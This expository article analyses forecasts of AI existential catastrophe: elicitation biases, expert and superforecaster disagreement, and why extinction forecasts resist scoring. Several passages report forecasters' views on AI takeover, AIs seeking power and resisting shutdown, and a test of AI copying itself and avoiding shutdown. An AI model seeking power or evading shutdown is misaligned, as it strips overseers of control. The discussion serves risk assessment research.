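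These are good arguments against the idea that researchers had a tiny number in mind and wrote it down wrongly. They are less convincing against the possibility that many had no number in mind, only a sense that extinction was very unlikely, and chose 5% because it is near the bottom of a 0-to-100 scale. Researchers have more practice with numbers than most people, which should help, but nobody has run the experiment on them. AI Impacts could run it by giving a random half of its next respondents the "1 in X" version.

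Better methods for eliciting small probabilities are still at an early stage. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". One suggestion, made in a reply to the institute's plans titled *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, is to test how well each forecaster handles small probabilities and give more weight to those who do it well. Another is to ask people whether extinction is more or less likely than some event whose frequency is known.

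The format also affects how to combine answers. If one person says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in a million, the average probability is about 5%. Averaging the X values in "1 in X" instead gives about 1 in 500,000, or 0.0002%. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* shows AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The mean probability of such a set depends almost entirely on the few highest answers.

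The problem mainly affects small probabilities. Expressed as humanity's chance of surviving to 2100, the same two medians are 95% and 99.99999%, and most people would call both of those high. A forecast near 50%, like the one on question 4118, is probably much less sensitive to the format, because people are equally familiar with "50%" and "1 in 2". It can still depend on which outcomes the question lists.

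### Support theory and partition dependence

Yudkowsky warned traders in his market that a category tends to gain probability when someone divides it into parts. Psychologists have two main explanations for such effects. Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, starts from the idea that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, and the strength of that evidence is its support, *s*. The judged probability of *A* is its share of the total:

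P(*A*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(not *A*)).

Naming the ways something could happen usually makes people judge it more likely, because they remember possibilities they had overlooked and imagine each one more vividly. For example, people tend to give "death from natural causes" a lower probability than the sum of their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and all other illnesses, even though both cover the same deaths.

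For example, someone might have 5 units of support for "a positive transition by 2300" and 5 units for "no positive transition", so their answer is 5/10, or 50%. A question writer then replaces the second option with four specific ones: an AI catastrophe, some other catastrophe, a permanent human dictatorship, and a world with no superintelligence or no stable outcome yet. If the person gives these 3, 1, 2 and 2 units, the total for no positive transition rises from 5 to 8. The answer for a positive transition falls to 5/13, or 38%, even though the person has learned nothing new about AI.

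Partition dependence is the tendency to spread probability evenly across whatever options a question offers. A person with no idea of the answer would give 50% to each of two options and 20% to each of five. Most people have some idea, so they start from the even split and adjust, but usually not far enough. A simple model of this is

answer = *w* × (1/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × belief,

where *n* is the number of options and *w* is the weight that the person gives to the even split. The table applies the formula with an invented weight of 0.4.

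| Belief about a positive transition | Answer when it is one of two options | Answer when it is one of five options |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 14% |
| 30% | 38% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 68% | 56% |

With this weight, moving from two options to five lowers the probability given to a positive transition by 12 percentage points, whatever the person believes. The question writer could instead raise that probability by splitting success, rather than failure, into several options. If three of the five options were kinds of positive transition, the person who believed 50% would give them a total of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 54%.

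Both explanations imply that this person's probability falls from 50% to 38%, so the fall alone wouldn't show which was right. A better test would keep two options but describe the second as "no positive transition, for example because of an AI catastrophe, some other catastrophe, a permanent dictatorship or a failure to build superintelligence". Support theory implies that the longer description would lower the probability of a positive transition, while partition dependence implies no change because there are still two options.

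Partition dependence could explain part of the puzzle in AI Impacts' results. An even split across the five-point scale gives "extremely bad" 20%. The extinction question has two answers, yes and no, so an even split gives extinction 50%. If respondents were drawn even slightly towards these starting points, they would give higher answers to the extinction question, as they did. Other differences between the questions could have had the same effect.

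The 50% on question 4118 is an even split between two options. The 19% that Metaculus users gave the world with benevolent superintelligence, one of the five worlds in Aaronson and Barak's essay, is close to an even split among five. This may be a coincidence, since the questions have different deadlines and standards for success. Forecasters who have studied the subject should also rely less on an even split than people who are guessing.

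Some answers of 50% may mean "I don't know". Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared people who typed in a probability with people who marked it on a line from 0% to 100%. The line reduced answers of 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people who were worse with numbers. So a survey that asks people to type a probability would probably get more answers of 50% than one with a line, even if people's beliefs were the same.

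Forecasts of dates and quantities have the same problem. Tournaments commonly divide the possible values into bins and collect a probability for each (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*). A question about when superintelligence will arrive might have four bins: by 2030, 2031 to 2050, 2051 to 2100, and later or never. A forecaster who divides probability evenly among them gives a 75% chance of arrival by 2100. If the bins are instead by 2100, 2101 to 2200, 2201 to 2300, and later or never, the same approach gives only 25%. Questions with broader options are also vulnerable, including one in which an expert panel chose among three scenarios for AI progress.

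The number of outcomes a question lists can affect the forecast, and no number is neutral. A longer list can correct a forecast by reminding people of outcomes they had forgotten, or distort it by listing far-fetched outcomes separately. Listing outcomes that don't overlap is a good way to make a forecaster's probabilities consistent, but the total for success will depend partly on how many kinds of failure are listed. Question writers can measure this effect by giving different lists to random groups of forecasters. If the total for a positive transition is 50% with one list and 38% with another, reporting both figures is more honest than reporting only one.

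### The Harvard event study

Surveys usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between their results comes from the wording. On 11 March 2026, Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk before and after Soares presented the case that superintelligence would kill everyone. Kestin raised counterarguments in a conversation with Soares. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

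The survey included the AI Impacts question about AI advances causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Before the talk, the Harvard audience gave a median of about 50% and a mean of 50.5%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Someone who compared only the medians might conclude that the audience thought AI was ten times as dangerous as the researchers did.

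The audience, however, had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Comparing their answers with other surveys gives some idea of how unusual they were. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. 70% of US voters had agreed with the same statement in 2023, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Since the wording was the same, these gaps must come mostly from who answered and when. AI advanced considerably between the surveys.

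Kestin and Soares added an instruction to the original probability question to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which made it a conditional forecast. Anyone who expected governments to restrain the companies, and thought this would reduce the risk, should give a higher answer to the Harvard question than to the original.

The researchers could enter any number, while the audience chose one of seven bins: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Kestin and Soares counted each audience answer as the midpoint of its bin. A researcher's typical answer of 5% would go into the second bin and count as 12.5%. Even if everyone in the audience had put the risk at 1 in 15 million, the mean would have been 2.5%, the midpoint of the lowest bin. The audience's median was in the middle bin, 40–60%, where an even split across the seven bins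 would also put it.

Each bin also had a verbal label, and some labels could have raised the answers. The 20–40% bin was labeled "possible but unlikely", and the under-5% bin "very unlikely or impossible". Someone who would have typed 3% might well describe extinction as "possible but unlikely". If they chose by the words instead of the numbers, their answer would count as 30%.

Turning 5% into 12.5% is not enough to explain a median of 50%. Who chose to attend probably explains more of it than anything else. But the study can't show how much each difference contributed, as Kestin and Soares largely acknowledge. They could have learned more by randomly assigning audience members to four versions of the question, with or without the added instruction and with either bins or a space for a number. The audience would still have been self-selected, but in the same way for all four versions.

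Comparing the audience's answers before and after the talk avoids most of these problems, because the same people answered the same question twice. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Some of that rise may reflect social pressure, since people had just heard the speaker argue for a high number. The bins also exaggerated the change in the median, which could only jump from one bin's midpoint to another's. It went from 50% to 70%, even though 61% of the audience chose the same bin both times.

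## What different groups forecast and why they disagree

People with opposing views on AI risk give very different forecasts even when they answer identical questions, so differences in wording can't explain those gaps. In several studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 differed by factors of between five and more than a hundred, in some cases after months of discussion.

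### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers are probably swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions.

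Over four stages, participants forecast individually, then worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons. The institute offered prizes for good reasons, to encourage people to persuade one another. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

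| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

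These figures are medians, and the AI experts' come from only about 30 people. The groups differed most about the near future. The AI experts' forecast for a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters', but their forecast for one by 2100 was less than six times as high. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

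Some of the disagreement has nothing to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high forecasts for AI risk also tended to give high forecasts for biological and nuclear risks. Experts gave higher forecasts than superforecasters for catastrophe and extinction overall, though the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when events won't soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. These findings fit that explanation,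 but people who expected the danger to arrive late would also make moderate short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones.

Participants also blamed the format. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey thought the organizers spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting most of what they had been thinking by the time the replies came.

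The two groups agreed much more about what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more discussion. It recruited 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 people in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the institute expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. It found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

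*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration between people concerned about AI risk and sceptics. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and work out together what evidence would change their minds. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each person had a video call with an opponent every two weeks.

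The institute picked these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about superforecasters or AI experts in general. The study is better suited to testing whether discussion can close such a gap and to finding out what the two sides disagree about.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first forecast) | 0.10% | 25% |
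| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so little of the change was due to the sceptics' arguments. By the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%.

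The definition of existential catastrophe was narrower than Ord's. It covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", which meant that annual world output would stay below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years starting before 2100. World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion.

One critic objected that this definition leaves out most AI takeovers. AIs that seized power would probably run a fast-growing economy and might keep some people alive. The AIs could kill billions of people and rule forever, and the answer would still be no if a million people survived. The critic thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI takeover. A forecaster who agreed and answered 5% would therefore put the total risk at about 20%.

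The organizers replied that they had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition but could not write satisfactory resolution criteria for a permanent dystopia or the destruction of humanity's potential. Their concerned advisers had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough. The concerned group's 20% suggests that many of its members expected a takeover to end in extinction or collapse, but the question didn't measure how much risk either side saw in takeovers that left more people alive.

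The sceptics' median probability that 60% of humanity would die was eight times their median for existential catastrophe, so they did think it much harder to kill everyone than to kill most people. But the concerned group's forecast for 60% of humanity dying was still 32 times the sceptics'. The groups therefore disagree about much more than whether a few people would survive, though this question doesn't cover takeovers that kill less than 60% of humanity.

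### The search for a decisive test

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would do most to change their forecasts for 2100. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made forecasts on 33 of them. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how a crux works with someone who puts the risk at 25%, sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event, and would drop to 6.2% if it happened. For consistency, this person must rise to 29.7% if it does not happen, because

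0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

One of the most useful questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. But the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 1.2 percentage points on average, from 22.7 to 21.5.

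The sceptics started with such low estimates that a small effect was almost inevitable. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because that chance alone would put the risk above 0.1%. Events before 2030 may also reveal little about the seventy years that follow.

The two groups also had different main uncertainties, so evidence that would sway one would often not sway the other. The questions most likely to change the concerned group's forecasts were mostly about progress in alignment, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems harmfully seeking power. The near-term economic effects of AI, a common subject of debate, mattered little to either group.

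### What the two sides expected after 2100

The groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of several severe outcomes in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and average human wellbeing below 4 out of 10. The concerned group expected most of the risk to fall before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium.

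If the sceptics' 30% builds up at a constant yearly rate, the chance of one of these outcomes is about 2.7% by 2100 and 9% by 2300, when Metaculus's question 4118 closes. A person could therefore give 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100 and still think AI has a substantial chance of causing one of these outcomes by 2300. The longer period and the broader list of harms both bring the two sides' forecasts closer together, but the 30% and 40% figures don't show how much each contributes.

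Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought that by 2100 AI would very likely outperform people on cognitive tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI having at least as much power over humans as humans have over other species was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450, long after question 4118 closes. Not everyone thought AI gaining this much power would be bad, so these dates are not forecasts of a catastrophe. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long list of tasks would continue to require people.

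### Samotsvety's forecast

Forecasters with good records do not always give low estimates of AI risk. The three founders of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, were among the top four on the leaderboard of the forecasting platform INFER. In 2022, 11 of the group's members gave a combined forecast of a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, with individual forecasts ranging from 3% to 91.5%.

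The 25% forecast assumes that no catastrophe happens before APS systems, the capable, planning AI in Carlsmith's argument, arrive. If an earlier catastrophe has a 5% chance, the unconditional forecast is 0.95 × 25%, or about 24%. This adjustment is far smaller than the disagreement within the group.

Samotsvety calculated its 25% by dropping the highest and lowest answers and taking the geometric mean of the odds of the rest, so a few very high answers had less influence than they would have had on a simple average. For example, the geometric mean of the odds for forecasts of 5% and 60% (1 to 19 and 3 to 2) gives a probability of about 22%, while the simple average is 32.5%.

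Samotsvety also gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070. The Good Judgment superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave 6% on a similar question, but theirs covered only AGI that had escaped human control. A few Samotsvety members are also superforecasters. Most members had read Carlsmith's report, which they discussed over several weekly meetings.

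Many of the members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has long taken AI risk seriously. The five who had not been heavily involved in it before joining gave a combined 14% for takeover, compared with the group's 25%. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, and the group had recruited some members through social connections. But even 14% is far above the sceptics' forecasts, which makes it hard to attribute low forecasts to forecasting skill alone.

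### Field's survey and the 2026 expert panel

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for beliefs that might explain why some experts are more concerned than others. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated how familiar they were with various concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

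The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The two clusters did not disagree on everything. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

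Field's survey can show which beliefs go together, but not whether one causes another. The response rate was 10%, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The ratings also don't translate into probabilities, so they can't show how much of a gap between forecasts of 0.12% and 20% comes from seeing AI as a tool.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who make monthly forecasts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June 2026, including the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The experts gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the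 best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel answered for both scenarios, so the fivefold difference by 2100 reflects what experts think faster progress would do. In their comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt effective safeguards before one killed a tenth of humanity. Assuming rapid progress, the median forecast was a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI.

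The 10% forecast assumes rapid progress. An expert who gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance, and used the slow-progress figure for everything else, would have an overall forecast of 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). The panel's earlier figure of 23% for rapid progress is not a suitable weight because, as discussed under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), it is the average expert's forecast of what share of panelists will say that the world of 2030 most resembles the rapid scenario. The institute originally presented it as the probability of the scenario and changed its report after critics pointed out the error.

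The 2026 panel also forecast harms that need not kill anyone. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The adversarial collaboration's definition of existential catastrophe would exclude even a permanent global dictatorship if the population and economy stayed large enough.

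Fast progress could also bring benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel forecast a 10-year increase in life expectancy if AI progress is rapid. Someone could, without contradiction, expect rapid progress to make a catastrophe more likely and also to make life better if no catastrophe happens. A forecast of a positive transition needs estimates of both the risk of catastrophe and how good life would be without one, but most studies comparing experts with superforecasters have concentrated on the risk.

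### Whether the groups had different outcomes in mind

The usual order of the groups' forecasts reverses for a much smaller disaster. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts differ over how likely a harmful event is to grow into a global catastrophe.

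By the end of the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's forecast for the death of 60% of humanity was 32 times the sceptics', and its forecast for existential catastrophe was 167 times theirs. Definitions explain some of the difference between headline figures, but a large gap remains when both sides forecast the same outcome.

Definitions matter more when the figures come from separate studies. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, whereas the tournament's AI experts gave 3% for extinction alone. The leaders could have agreed with those experts about extinction and still reported a much higher number. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median of 5%, which also includes disempowerment, so the 20-point difference between them and the safety leaders is probably due more to who answered than to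 definitions.

### Whether the groups had different timelines

Doubt that advanced AI will arrive this century does not seem to be the main reason superforecasters give low forecasts for AI catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

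A survey after the 2022 tournament provides a more direct test of whether different AGI timelines explain the disagreement. If they do, the groups should give similar forecasts when they all assume that AGI arrives by 2070.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
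| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

When the questions assumed AGI, the ratio between the 2100 forecasts fell from about nine to six, but the gap almost tripled, from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. The test is imperfect because fewer than 25 AI experts answered and the questions that assumed AGI covered extinction from any cause. Still, different expectations about AGI can't account for most of the gap.

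Disagreement about how quickly events would follow AGI may matter more. Alexander suggested that the tournament's superforecasters might have given only a 50% chance of superintelligence once AGI existed, but the tournament had no question about superintelligence. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans four centuries later than the concerned group did, which fits this suggestion. The superforecasters' forecast of extinction by 2200 was also three times their forecast for 2100, while the experts' was only a sixth higher, so the superforecasters seem to expect a larger share of the danger to come after 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the long delay that sceptics expect between powerful AI and human displacement as a question for further research.

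### Base rates and causal arguments

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which drove many large mammals on most continents to extinction. Both groups used base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past, but they disagreed about which past events are similar to the arrival of superintelligence.

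The concerned group relied on a causal argument that alignment is a hard problem nobody has solved, that competition encourages companies to be careless, and that AIs with very different goals may all find it useful to gain power and resist being shut down. The sceptics doubted arguments with so many steps and so few real examples. They also thought people would probably solve alignment in time, and that killing everyone would be extremely difficult. In the tournament, some teams had argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of finding them.

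The sceptics' main argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the concerned group's was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarize the other's case well. But a reader of the institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's main argument, so the sides may have understood each other less well than the organizers thought.

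In the same discussion, another reader defended the length of the concerned group's arguments, saying that someone who expects a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. A superforecaster replied that this did not make long arguments any more reliable, and that a sound argument should have persuaded careful people with good forecasting records. Others pointed out that those records were on geopolitical questions a few months ahead, that several concerned participants had equally good records, and that the institute had chosen these superforecasters for their scepticism.

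This difference in reasoning is the best supported of the proposed explanations, because it matches what participants wrote and persisted after they had heard the other side. It doesn't show who is right, and neither do later results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, but that short-range accuracy had no clear relationship with beliefs about long-range risk. The difference in reasoning also doesn't explain why a person trusts one kind of evidence more than another. The institute has suggested studying whether people who trust many-step arguments about AI also trust them on other subjects, which would help separate a general habit of reasoning from a special attachment to this conclusion about AI.

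### Who took part

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out far more often (51% against 19%). One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that humanity might soon go extinct. The institute could test this by recruiting academics from unrelated fields willing to spend as much time on a tournament.

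The 2026 panel is some evidence that forecasts depend on who is recruited. Its experts gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, even assuming rapid progress. The tournament's AI experts had given 12% for a catastrophe of the same size without that assumption. AI advanced a great deal between the two studies, which might have been expected to raise forecasts. The most plausible reason the panel's figures are lower is that it draws on a wider range of people, although four years of events could also have changed experts' minds.

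Selection affects superforecasters too. They earned the title on short-range questions, where assuming that little will change is often right, and that habit could make them slow to recognize an unprecedented danger. Selection in both groups can widen the gap between their forecasts, but we can't tell from this which group's forecast is too high or too low.

### How well they knew the arguments

After the tournament, Alexander argued that many participants had never properly encountered the case for AI risk, and that a few months of discussion among dozens of other questions was not enough. The adversarial collaboration was partly a response to such criticism. The institute gave the sceptics background reading, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts from organizations including DeepMind, but their median forecast barely changed. Unfamiliarity with the case for AI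 risk therefore can't be the main reason these 11 people gave low forecasts. A random group of superforecasters might have changed their forecasts more, since the institute had chosen sceptics.

Field's results suggest that familiarity plays a modest role among AI experts in general. Most (63%) had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that different goals can lead to the same subgoals, or had only heard the name. People who knew the concept better were less likely to say that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field therefore overstates the result in concluding that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern. Concern may also explain some of the familiarity, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

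Field also had participants read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed their views. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A few minutes' reading is also a weak test of how deeper study might affect people's views.

In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that a change of mind among people the participants trust would signal surprising new evidence. But some participants may simply have expected to follow their peers, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the forecasts alone.

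## Whether such forecasts can be scored or trusted

The sceptics' and the concerned group's final forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred, and no scoring rule will soon show which was closer. Forecasters can usually learn from their mistakes because most of their questions are answered within months. Three obstacles prevent this when the question is whether humanity will reach a stable, positive world with superintelligence.

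Any track record on extinction questions will favour low forecasts, because these questions can be scored only if humanity survives. If humanity has not died out by 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction by that date a 0% chance will have a perfect Brier score of 0, and one who gave it a 20% chance will have 0.04, even if 20% was the better estimate on the evidence.

Another obstacle is that Question 4118 closes in 2300, so a prize for accuracy would motivate almost nobody. At 3% interest, $100 paid then is worth about three cents today.

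Finally, someone has to judge whether the resulting world is "positive" and "stable". Forecasters today can't agree on a standard, and they don't know who will apply it, though in a permanent dictatorship the judge would probably work for the dictator.

### Markets on the end of the world

Prediction markets pay people for being right, so traders normally have a reason to bet according to their beliefs. Suppose a trader thinks humanity has a 20% chance of dying out by a certain date and can buy either of two tickets. The table ignores interest.

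| Ticket | Humanity survives (80%) | Humanity dies out (20%) | Average payout on paper | Value to the trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $100 on extinction | $0 | $100, with nobody to spend it | $20 | $0 |
| Pays $100 on survival | $100 | $0, with nobody to miss it | $80 | Almost $100 |

Nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, so a trader would value a prediction market's tickets the same whether they put extinction at 2% or 60%. The market's implied probability of extinction would therefore be close to zero whatever traders believed. Real markets are less extreme because traders could have spent their stakes before extinction, and because people who bet play money often just want to show what they think. The bias also shrinks if a catastrophe leaves survivors who can collect.

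The price in a market on question 4118 could also be too high or too low. If superintelligence had ended poverty, an extra $100 would be worth very little, so traders would pay too little for a ticket that pays out on a positive transition. They would also pay too little for the opposite ticket, because some of its payouts would come in futures with no people to collect them.

Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* cancels all bets if everyone dies, so it never has to pay traders who are dead. With 28 traders, the prices were 33% for an "AI winter", 27% for benign superintelligence, 17% for an effective international moratorium and 23% for anything else. Like the prices in Yudkowsky's market, these are conditional, in this case on survival. Two traders could agree on the 27% even if one gave humanity a 95% chance of surviving to 2035 and the other gave it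 10%. Their overall probabilities for benign superintelligence would then be about 26% and 3%.

The option names are also misleading. The market's creator will count any superintelligence as benign if humanity still exists, even if it has killed many people. "AI winter" includes a world where companies are racing to build superintelligence without political restraint but have not yet succeeded. The 27% is therefore closer to a forecast that superintelligence will exist, given that humanity survives, than to a forecast of a positive transition.

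### Reading expectations from interest rates

A pessimist can still profit from being right if the optimist pays first. For example, an optimist could give a pessimist $80 today in return for $100 in twenty years if humanity is still alive. Ignoring interest, a pessimist who gives extinction by then a 20% chance expects to break even, and anyone more worried expects to gain.

Ordinary borrowing has a similar structure, so interest rates might reveal what people expect from AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develop this idea. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In either case, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

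*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *h* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With 1% impatience, *γ* = 1, 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people come to expect 7% growth, it rises to 8%. If they instead expect growth to stay at 2% but see a 5% yearly risk of extinction, it also rises to 8%.

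Interest rates might therefore indicate when people expect AI to transform the world, but not whether they expect the result to be good. In the forum post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They said that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. Rates alone can't show which explanation is right, and these rates date from 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI.

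Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People might save more now if they expected growth to bring new goods, such as treatments that add decades to life, and wanted to be able to afford them. The argument about extinction is also doubtful, because many people who fear doom may keep saving for retirement, either from habit or because they plan for the futures in which they will need the money. A rise in rates would also be hard to interpret, since heavy government borrowing and data centre construction can push rates up even if nobody expects superintelligence.

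### Scoring forecasters against one another

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to reward forecasts without waiting for the event. Their method is a form of intersubjective resolution, which means scoring a forecast against what other forecasters or a later panel say. It has four steps:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong track records.
2. Divide them into teams that cannot communicate with each other.
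3. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other team.
4. Pay larger prizes to people whose predictions are closer to that median.

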